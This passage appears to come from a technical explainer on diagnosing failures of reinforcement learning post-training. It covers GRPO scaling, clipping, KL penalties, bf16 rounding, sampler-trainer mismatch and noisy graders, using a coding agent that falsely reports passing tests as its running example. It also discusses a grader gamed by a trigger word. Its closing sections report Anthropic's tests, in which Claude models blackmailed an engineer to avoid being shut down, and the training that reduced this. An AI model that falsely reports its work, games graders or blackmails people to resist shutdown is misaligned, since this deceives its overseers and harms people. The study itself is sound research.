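A reward model can also rank outputs correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Suppose it always scores an honest report above an otherwise identical false one, but only by 0.01. Its ranking accuracy on these pairs is perfect, but with unscaled rewards the correction is a hundredth as large as it would be with a grader that scored them 1 and 0. GRPO can remove this difference if nothing else affects the score, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70 then give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 0.

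But reward models also respond to style, length and other features. If those features vary the score within a group by a standard deviation of 0.1, honest and false reports are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart after the division. They would be two standard deviations apart if the reward depended only on the report and half the reports were false. The group's rewards still vary plenty, but little of that variation comes from the target behaviour.

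### When the reward differs but the model does not change

The evidence for an update failure comes from groups in the top-left cell in which honest reports score higher. The cause can be in the training objective, such as clipping, the KL penalty or poor credit assignment, or in the implementation of the update, such as rounding or mismatched software.

Clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can raise the probability of a rare token, so it is more likely to slow a correction than to stop it. Suppose an honest report depends on one token with a probability of 0.01. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.012. If its probability rose by 20 per cent with every batch, it would reach 0.5 after about 21 batches. Kim and colleagues set the upper limit at 28 per cent, which would shorten this to 16. The limit is much looser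 for a common token that training penalises, whose probability can fall from 0.99 to about 0.79 before the clip takes effect.

A KL penalty can stop one. With a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty, training maximises the mean reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. When the false-report rate changes, the reward term has slope $-d$ in $p$ and the penalty term has slope $-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-odds of a false report. The two cancel at

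$$z=z_{\text{ref}}-\frac{d}{\beta}.$$

With a reward gap of 1 and the penalty weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the log-odds of a false report can fall by 25, so the penalty is no obstacle. With a gap of 0.1, they can fall by 2.5, which is enough to cut false reports from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, but only from 97.4 per cent to 75 per cent. With a gap of 0.01, a rate that starts at 50 per cent stops falling at 44 per cent. Only the ratio of the gap to the weight matters, so a weak reward can leave the agent at the same rate as a heavy penalty. In GRPO, $d$ in this formula is the reward gap divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

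The penalty also acts on groups with identical rewards. It is the only source of gradient in those groups, as Yu and colleagues note, so the gradient norm can stay above zero even when the rewards contribute nothing to it.

Simple GRPO assigns credit poorly because it gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Yu and colleagues had a language model check the steps in answers to 500 mathematics problems. Training penalised the 51.5 per cent of steps in wrong answers that were correct, and reinforced the 6.6 per cent of steps in right answers that were faulty. Some of this averages out, because sound steps also appear in successful rollouts, where training reinforces them. The rest is noise, which grows with the number of actions in an episode.

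The original form of GRPO also puts long episodes at a disadvantage, because it averages the update over the tokens of each rollout. Each token in a 20,000-token episode gets a fortieth of the weight of a token in a 500-token episode, and a 50-token closing message makes up 0.25 per cent of the long episode. The coding agent's false reports occur on exactly those tasks where the closing message gets the least weight. Some versions of GRPO divide by a constant instead of the rollout's length, which removes this difference in token weight.

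### Updates too small to register

Training software usually stores a model's weights twice. The optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy, which the software then rounds to a 16-bit format, most often bf16, to generate rollouts and compute gradients. A bf16 number has only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.025, the median weight in one small model, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the master weight has to move by about 0.00006 before the rounded weight changes. At the learning rates common in reinforcement learning, one step moves the master weight by roughly 0.000001, so it may take 60 steps in the same direction to change the rounded weight.

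*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.8 per cent of the bf16 weights still had their original values after the first four optimiser steps of a run. The figure was 90.8 per cent with fp16, a 16-bit format that has finer steps but a narrower range than bf16. Training with fp16 also needed fewer iterations to reach a given reward. Adding digits to a simulated version of bf16 narrowed the gap, which supports rounding as a cause.

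*Stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct, also caught up with fp16. Doubling the learning rate did too, but at high rewards the model had drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point. On two mathematics benchmarks, ordinary bf16 usually caught up later in training, so in these runs rounding mostly delayed learning.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found larger effects. One optimiser step on 64 logic puzzles raised accuracy on those puzzles from 17 to 84 per cent without rounding, but with rounding accuracy was only 19 per cent even after three steps. They estimate that the model generating the rollouts lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. For the coding agent, a run of 50 steps could therefore end before most of the correction had reached the model that users would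 get. If the learning rate falls to zero during the run, some of the correction may never reach that model. Unbiased rounding combined with training on the rounded copy did better than standard rounding in 18 of 25 matched comparisons and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points across all 25.

The usual check in training software compares the trainer's probabilities with those from the program that generated the rollouts. It misses this lag because both use the rounded weights. Gao and Gao found that these probabilities differed by about 0.01 in log-probability per token throughout training, while the difference between the master copy and the rounded copy, which standard software does not compute, grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

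Without a 32-bit master copy of the weights, updates lost to rounding are lost permanently. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a 32-bit copy accumulates small updates until they cross a rounding boundary, while pure bf16 training discards each one. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that, in tests on robot-control models, rounding erased 79 to 99 per cent of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 96 to 99.95 per cent at 0.00001. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses an even lower rate of 0.000001.

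### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model selects, occasionally causing large differences in the probabilities.

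They also derived why an average can hide the problem. If $\pi$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is

$$k=\pi+(1-\pi)e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the odds the programs give a token differ by a factor of two. The probability ratio is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. A batch of mostly high-probability tokens can therefore have an average ratio close to 1 even if the programs' probabilities differ sharply at the few tokens where the model is uncertain.

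Weighting each token's update by the ratio $k$ corrects for the mismatch in that token's probability, but a few very large ratios can then dominate the gradient. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weighting made their bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times as large as it was with no weighting. Practical methods cap or discard extreme ratios, which introduces some bias.

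*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing a standard sampler with one that matches the trainer bit for bit. A mixture-of-experts model reached a training reward of 0.753 with the matching sampler. With the standard one, its reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. In a separate test, the team recomputed the probabilities of sampled tokens after each of the first ten updates. With the standard sampler, 17.3 per cent of these probabilities had moved in the opposite direction to the token's advantage, and with the matching sampler none had. This is an update failure in the strict sense, because the rollouts varied and the rewards were right, but the update moved some probabilities the wrong way.

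The mismatch between sampler and trainer did not always show in the logs. In one GRPO run, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, while the measured divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat. The mismatch was easier to see in *LongCat-Next* (2026), a model that handles text, images and sound. Its runs often collapsed because of a few tokens, or even one, to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer about 0.01. Entropy, gradient norm and the mismatch all rose together.

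The cause can be a single setting. Nazemi and colleagues prevented a collapse by switching off one compiler optimisation in the sampler, and this change slowed each step by less than 2 per cent.

Lowering the learning rate has opposite effects on mismatch and rounding. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the disagreement between the programs changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. It therefore recommends halving the learning rate at intervals. But smaller updates are less likely to cross a rounding boundary, so a developer who lowers the rate to stop a collapse may end up with a model that hardly changes.

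The causes leave these traces in the logs:

| Cause | Usual trace |
|---|---|
| Clipping | A large share of clipped tokens, and only when the algorithm takes several steps on each batch |
| KL penalty | Reward and divergence from the reference both level off while many groups still have differing rewards |
| Poor credit assignment | Nothing unusual in the batch averages; false reports decline more slowly on longer episodes |
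| Rounding with a master copy | Normal gradients but little change in behaviour for tens of steps; trainer and sampler agree |
| Rounding without a master copy | Normal gradients, but the model stays close to its starting point |
| Sampler and trainer mismatch | Sometimes entropy, gradient norm and disagreement rise together; sometimes only the reward falls |

An update failure can also end up looking like a sampling failure. Gao and Gao tried unbiased rounding in the sampler without training on the same rounded copy. On school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell from 61 to 13 per cent within 20 steps as it began to repeat the same tokens. The share of clipped tokens rose, and once every answer in every group was wrong, the gradient norm fell to zero. A developer who looked only at the end of the log would see identical rewards and no gradient, and might conclude that the problems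 were too hard for the model. The start of the log would rule this out, because the model was solving most of the problems then.

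## How does reward noise come to look like a weak update?

Suppose the developers replace their grader with a judge, a language model that reads the agent's closing message alongside its command log and scores it. On average the judge scores honest reports higher than false ones, but it often gives the same report a different score on a second reading. Rewards differ within groups and the gradient norm is far from zero, so the signal doesn't appear to be missing. But false reports decline slowly, much as they would if the learning rate were too low.

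### Errors that average out

Suppose the judge marks reports out of ten. Honest reports average 6 and false ones average 5, and each mark includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors don't change the average reward gap, which is 1. The plain policy gradient is proportional to the reward, so errors that average zero and are independent of the rollout don't change the expected step.

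Individual steps become erratic, though. In a group with eight honest and eight false reports, the difference between the two average marks is still 1 in expectation, but its standard deviation is now also 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the false reports get the higher average mark in about one group in six, but the errors cancel over many groups.

With GRPO the errors also shrink the average step, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's rewards. When half the reports are false, the errors raise that spread from 0.5 to about 2.06, so the average step falls to 24 per cent of what it would be without them. Someone watching the rate of false reports could not distinguish this from cutting the learning rate by three-quarters. Adam's rescaling has a similar effect even without GRPO's division, because noise makes the gradients larger.

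### Errors that shrink the gap

A grader that only accepts or rejects can't make errors that average zero. If it errs on an honest report, the reward drops from 1 to 0, and if it errs on a false report, the reward rises from 0 to 1. Both kinds of error narrow the gap. Let $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ be the false-negative rate, the share of honest reports that the grader rejects, and $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ the false-positive rate, the share of false reports that it accepts. The reward gap is then

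$$J=1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}.$$

Statisticians call $J$ *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information and −1 for one that is always wrong.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues worked out what GRPO does with such a grader. If $p$ is the share of rollouts with the unwanted behaviour on a given prompt, and $t$ counts updates, their simplest model gives

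$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-Jp.$$

Here $q$ is the average reward and $\sigma(p)$ is the reward's standard deviation, so $J/\sigma(p)$ is the reward gap after GRPO divides by $\sigma(p)$. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the policy gradient, as in the formula for log-odds, and the other converts a change in log-odds into a change in $p$.

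Only $J$ can change the sign of the right-hand side. When $J$ is positive, noise changes only the rate of learning, and the behaviour still declines towards zero. When $J$ is zero, the behaviour does not systematically rise or fall, and when $J$ is negative, training makes it universal.

If both error rates are 0.2, $J$ is 0.6. At $p=0.5$ the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 with or without the errors, so learning runs at 60 per cent of the clean rate. At $p=0.1$ the standard deviation is 0.439 with the errors and 0.3 without them, so learning runs at $0.6\times0.3/0.439$, or about 41 per cent, of the clean rate. At $p=0.01$ it runs at 15 per cent. A plain policy gradient would run at 60 per cent throughout. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a grader with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps, but their own equation gives a larger number once the behaviour has become rare.

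### What happened on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the result of each problem's test suite as correct, then flipped it at random, independently for each rollout. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8 per cent of 594 separate validation problems at the first attempt.

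| Youden's index | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The change of direction occurs at $J=0$, as the theory predicts. Above zero, the noisy runs look like slower versions of the clean one. With $J=0.7$, the model made 73 per cent of the clean gain, and a developer couldn't tell from that number whether to repair the grader or raise the learning rate.

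The collapse at −0.1 is much steeper than the gain at +0.3. The team suggests this may be because a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and the training software gives zero to any answer over the length limit. Those zeros would count as extra false negatives and push $J$ further down.

### The shape of the late decline

Noise and a low learning rate should eventually produce different curves. As false reports become rare, training has fewer examples of them to learn from. With a perfect grader, GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the rate of false reports falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of updates. If the grader sometimes rejects honest reports, the rewards keep varying even when every report is honest, so the divisor stays large and the rate falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Late in training, doubling the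 number of updates would therefore halve the rate of false reports if the grader makes such errors, and quarter it if the grader is perfect.

With a low learning rate, the same change in behaviour takes proportionally more updates, but the exponent stays the same. Solving the equation for a grader whose two error rates are both 0.2 shows how large the difference between a low learning rate and reward noise becomes. The step size is set so that a perfect grader reduces false reports from 50 to 10 per cent in 100 updates, and the lower learning rate is chosen to match the noisy run after those 100 updates.

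| Run | Updates to reach 10 per cent | Updates to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100 | 370 |
| Perfect grader, learning rate cut to 51 per cent | 194 | 720 |
| Noisy grader, full learning rate | 194 | 1,410 |

The two slow runs are hard to tell apart until they fall to 10 per cent, and after that the noisy one takes about twice as long. Using this difference in practice would require a label for each report that doesn't depend on the judge, a constant learning rate and no KL penalty. The long tasks would also have to resemble one another, since a few tasks where the behaviour is slow to change can flatten the curve by themselves.

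The evidence for the exponents is still weak. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data and say they can't judge the long-run behaviour. They cite the two runs with $J=0.3$ as support for the tail law, but the law predicts that the run without false negatives eventually does better, and that run did worse, at 14.6 against 16.0 per cent. The full equation explains this result better. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, as they were at the start, it predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The order reverses when wrong answers become rare. These runs therefore fit the early part of the curve but don't test its tail.

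For the coding agent, this means the more harmful kind of error can change during a run, from accepting false reports while most reports are false to rejecting honest ones once most are honest.

### The case that noise is destructive

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict this. Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), whose experiments had suggested that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. The supposedly wrong keys were answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct. After a fuller check with stronger models and by hand, they removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong.

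Training on these keys gave accuracy 9.0 points lower than clean training on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training on these keys. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10 to 100 per cent, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

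They then tried five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. TIS caps the weights that correct for mismatch between sampler and trainer. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all identical and raises the upper clipping limit, SAPO adapts the clipping, and PGFC corrects for a known error rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

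The pattern also held for human mistakes. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five larger models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

With all keys wrong, the average reward on the training dashboard was 149 per cent higher than with clean keys and entropy was 9 per cent lower, so the wrong keys did not look like a weak update there. The reward was higher because the model was already inclined to give the answers that the wrong keys rewarded.

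### Does it matter whether errors are fixed?

Rad and colleagues drew a new error for every rollout, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of real graders, which are usually deterministic. This difference could reconcile the findings if fixed errors were the harmful kind.

A calculation for the coding agent shows why this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose one judge inverts a random 20 per cent of its verdicts, while another inverts every verdict on a fixed 20 per cent of long tasks. Youden's index averages 0.6 for both. If the agent treats all long tasks alike, so that a correction on one carries over fully to the rest, the fixed errors cancel across tasks. Under GRPO they do less harm than the random errors, because rewards within each group are consistent and their spread isn't inflated. Learning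 runs at 60 per cent of the clean rate at every value of $p$, whereas with random errors it drops to 41 per cent at $p=0.1$.

At the other extreme, if the agent learns each task separately, it ends up never making false reports on 80 per cent of the tasks and always making them on the other 20 per cent. Further training doesn't change this. Fixed errors therefore change the end point only to the extent that the agent can tell the affected inputs from the others. If the judge fails on truncated logs, for example, the truncation might let the agent do so.

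Experiments are consistent with this. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes two examples. When Plesner and colleagues inverted every verdict in up to 15 per cent of groups, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean run. Inverting 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 without noise. It isn't clear from the survey whether the same questions stayed inverted from one pass to the next, so neither result quite establishes the effect of permanent errors.

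Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Lv and colleagues lost about four points with 40 per cent of questions inverted, which counts as evidence of robustness when the baseline is the untrained model. Zhu and Kang lost between 1.5 and 9.8 points and call noise destructive because they measure the shortfall from clean training. Their comparison is better for a model that starts out failing on format, because their box-only reward shows how much of the gain needs no correct grading.

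The remaining difference is the kind of error. On a question with a wrong key, a correct answer never earns the reward, and a wrong answer earns it whenever it matches the key. Youden's index for that question is therefore negative, and strongly so if the key is the model's most common wrong answer. Random flips at a rate below one half leave the index positive on every question. Consistent errors also don't inflate the spread within a group, which may be why dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't help Zhu and Kang.

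It is still unclear whether longer training would close the gap. With half the answer keys wrong, performance on the hardest benchmark showed signs of collapse after 400 steps while the clean run kept improving, which a delay alone would not easily explain. A decisive test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same proportion of inverted verdicts, keeping the choice of which verdicts to invert fixed in one run and redrawing it in the other.

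### When noise changes the end point

Gupta and Joshi concluded in October 2026 that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader for arithmetic tasks accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. If the coding agent's judge accepted any report that mentioned a green build, the error might be rare at first and then spread as training reinforced the phrase. Youden's index would fall during the run, so a measurement made beforehand would be too optimistic.

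With a KL penalty, even purely random grading errors can leave more false reports at the end of training, because they shrink the reward gap and the penalty then stops the decline in false reports sooner. With a plain policy gradient and a penalty weight of 0.3, a perfect grader reduces false reports from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent, while the grader with two error rates of 0.2 reduces them only to about 12 per cent. The noise therefore looks like an update failure in the final result as well as during training.

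The survey also reports results that $J$ alone cannot explain. When Lv and colleagues inverted 30 per cent of the rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although $J$ was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Corrections for known error rates

If noise merely rescales the reward, it should be possible to scale it back. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways of doing so. The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $r$ with

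$$\hat r=\frac{r-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}{1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}.$$

With both error rates at 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.33 for an acceptance and −0.33 for a rejection. Honest reports then average 1 and false ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader, but the correction multiplies the reward's variance by $1/J^2$, or 2.8 here.

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$. It weights a rollout's gradient by $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ if the grader accepts the rollout and by $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-1$ if the grader rejects it. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so the average weight is zero for an honest report and −0.6 for a false one. The expected update has the same direction as the clean update and $J$ times its length.

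Both corrections amount to multiplying the reward by a constant and adding another constant. GRPO's normalisation undoes this, so Cai and colleagues had to apply the corrections after the stage where GRPO would normally standardise the rewards. With a plain policy gradient and a baseline, the backward correction is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by $J$. If a developer tries it and false reports fall faster, this doesn't show that noise was the cause, because the same would happen if the learning rate had been too low.

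In tests with real grading errors, Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second grader. The forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points in four models. In another test, the false-negative rate depended on how the model formatted its answer, and a hash of the question and answer determined each flip, so the same answer to a question always got the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered the model's score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the corrected runs reached 31.2 and 31.9. Correction therefore worked even with fixed errors, but the corrected runs also omitted GRPO's usual normalisation, which may account for some of the difference.

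The uncorrected result fits poorly with the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format and the equation therefore predicts slow improvement. The equation describes average movement and leaves out the random drift that erratic steps cause. Training on noisy mathematics rewards also reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent, whereas the score stayed at about 74 with either correction. A low learning rate would keep a model close to its starting point, so a loss of unrelated skills alongside slow correction of the behaviour is some evidence for noise.

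*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a single pair of error rates, estimated from a small labelled set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With one reward model on a programming benchmark, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 9.01 to 10.50 per cent, but Llama-3.2-1B's only from 8.55 to 8.68. Like the method of Cai and colleagues, it assumes that $J$ is positive. A wrong answer key breaks that assumption for its own question, and no rescaling common to all questions can restore the sign. This probably explains why the forward correction failed for Zhu and Kang even though they gave it the true share of wrong keys.

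### Weak penalty or noisy penalty?

Developers might make the judge worse on purpose to learn how much it matters. Suppose it always accepts honest reports and catches false ones with probability $c$, the *catch rate*. A false report earns 0 if caught and 1 otherwise, so its mean reward is $1-c$. An honest report always earns 1, so the reward gap is $c$. The false report's reward has variance $c(1-c)$, which is zero for a perfect judge and largest at $c=0.5$.

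Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the average penalty and also makes the penalty random. If false reports then persist for longer, either change could be the cause. Testing more values of $c$ doesn't help, because each value sets both the average penalty and how random it is. Brown, Kirch and colleagues acknowledge this confound in one of their own experiments, where they did not run the control that would remove it.

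The control is a judge that gives every false report the mean reward, $1-c$, instead of tossing a coin. At $c=0.5$, each false report earns 0.5. The gap is the same as with the coin-tossing judge, but the reward for a false report no longer varies, so any difference between the two runs must come from the randomness. Another judge can keep the gap at 1 and add noise by randomly raising or lowering the reward for each false report by 0.5.

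The choice of algorithm matters here. The table gives the average step at $p=0.5$, relative to a perfect judge and assuming large groups.

| Reward for a false report | Gap | Variance | Plain policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 or 0.5, by coin toss | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.82 |

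GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which restores the halved gap to full strength when nothing else makes the rewards vary. A developer who ran only the constant-reward control with GRPO would therefore find no slowdown and might conclude that the size of the penalty doesn't matter. It does matter when style or code quality also affects the reward. It is safer to run the comparison first without the division, then with it to see what it changes.

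### Regrading the same rollouts

A more direct test is to have the judge grade all the long-task rollouts from one training step twice, compute the update that each set of grades would produce, without applying either, and measure the cosine between the two updates. The rollouts and the model are identical, so only the grading can make the directions differ. The cosine is 1 if the judge gives the same grades both times, even at a low learning rate, and lower if the grades are noisy. The calculation should exclude other inputs because their gradients could swamp those from the long tasks.

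There is a cheaper version. If the gradients of different rollouts are about equally long and roughly at right angles, the cosine between the updates is close to the correlation between the two sets of grades, which requires no gradients at all. For an accept-or-reject grader with independent errors, that correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{\sigma(p)^2}.$$

With both error rates at 0.2, the agreement between two gradings is 0.36 at $p=0.5$ and 0.17 at $p=0.1$. The square roots, 0.6 and 0.41, match the fractions of the clean learning rate that the GRPO equation gave. So when the reward depends only on the report, the square root of the agreement estimates how much noise has slowed GRPO.

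The developers can then confirm the diagnosis by changing only the grading. If the judge grades each report five times and the majority decides, an error rate of 0.2 falls to about 0.06 and $J$ rises from 0.6 to 0.88. At $p=0.1$ this would raise the rate of learning from 41 to 75 per cent of the clean rate. If false reports start to fall nearly twice as fast with the learning rate unchanged, noise was slowing the correction. On tasks that take an agent several hundred actions, reading the log four more times may add little compute compared with the rollout.

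Regrading detects only errors that change from one grading to the next. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys would give the same grades every time, and so would a test suite that never checks the closing message. So would a judge that always picks its most probable verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A cosine near 1 therefore rules out noise that is redrawn at each grading, but not a small or reversed reward gap. To measure the gap, the developers have to compare the judge's grades with independent labels for the same reports.

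## If a behaviour survives outside training, was it never penalised or did the correction not carry over?

Suppose the developers fix the judge. False test reports then become rare on the long Python tasks in training but persist in customers' Java projects. This may be a generalisation failure. But training may also have contained no long Java tasks, so the agent never lost reward for a false report on one. That would be *missing coverage*, a kind of sampling failure.

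The developers can't tell from the rate of false reports in customers' projects whether the behaviour was never penalised or the correction didn't carry over. After 100 updates, the earlier run with a transfer fraction of 0.1 had false reports on about 3 per cent of training tasks and 41 per cent of tasks in the new situation. The developers would see the same two rates if nothing carried over but 3.5 per cent of the long tasks in training were in Java. Only the contents of the training batches would distinguish these runs, so the developers have to count the long Java tasks in them.

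### Two questions about the training record

The developers need to know whether training penalised the behaviour in situations like the one where it survives. Finding Java tasks in the dataset isn't enough to show this. The agent must also have made false reports on some of them, and the grader must have scored those reports below honest ones. They also need to know whether the behaviour became rarer where training did penalise it. The answers give four cases:

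| | The behaviour fell where training penalised it | It did not fall there, or training penalised it nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalised it in situations like this one | The surviving cases differ from the trained ones in some way that the developers have overlooked | Suspect the update, or too few samples |
| Training did not penalise it in situations like this one | Missing coverage and failed transfer together | No correction existed to carry over, so look for an earlier fault |

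In the bottom-left case, both explanations are true because training had no Java tasks and the Python correction didn't carry over to Java. Adding Java tasks or making the correction broader might have prevented the failure, so it is more useful to ask which remedy works. Finding out requires an experiment, because the training record alone isn't enough.

In the bottom-right case, false reports are still common on Python tasks, so their persistence on Java tasks doesn't show whether a correction would transfer. This case is easy to mistake for a generalisation failure.

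### Why Claude models blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has investigated a behaviour that survived its safety training. In 2025 it placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas where they acted as autonomous agents. In one, a model with access to company email learned that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account for general readers, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

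Anthropic considered two main hypotheses. Badly designed rewards in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Or the behaviour might have come from the pretrained model, and post-training had failed to discourage it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account, divides the first hypothesis in two. The alignment training itself might have encouraged the behaviour, or training for skills might have done so as a side effect.

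Anthropic's researchers now think the behaviour survived largely because post-training didn't discourage it. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. The researchers suggest that a model in an unfamiliar agentic scenario falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

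Several experiments support this view. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a small model. Misalignment in the agentic tests fell slightly and levelled off early, but it should have risen if the rewards had encouraged it. In another experiment, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same chat training as a comparison model. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The team also applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model with different preparatory training. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterwards, and even the baseline improved.

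This evidence is stronger against faulty alignment rewards than against side effects of training for skills. The four-version experiment used only environments that target harmlessness, and the scaled-down run also concentrated on alignment data. Neither shows how extended training on rewards for programming or other skills affects the blackmail rate.

### What reduced the misalignment rate

The team then tried to fix the behaviour, mostly with supervised training because it is quicker to repeat. They mainly measured Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The scenarios involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

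| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that avoid the bait | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

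To get responses that reasoned about ethics, the team added instructions to the system prompt while generating the data, then removed them before training. The advice data was less like the tests. In these conversations, the model advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, but it faced no dilemma itself and used no tools. Another copy of Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent.

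Documents about the constitution, combined with stories, also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a separate experiment. In a reinforcement learning test, the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat environments containing harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Mixing the modified environments with the original ones made behaviour on the honeypots improve faster, by a small but significant amount.

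### Were the agentic samples missing, or did the chat training not transfer?

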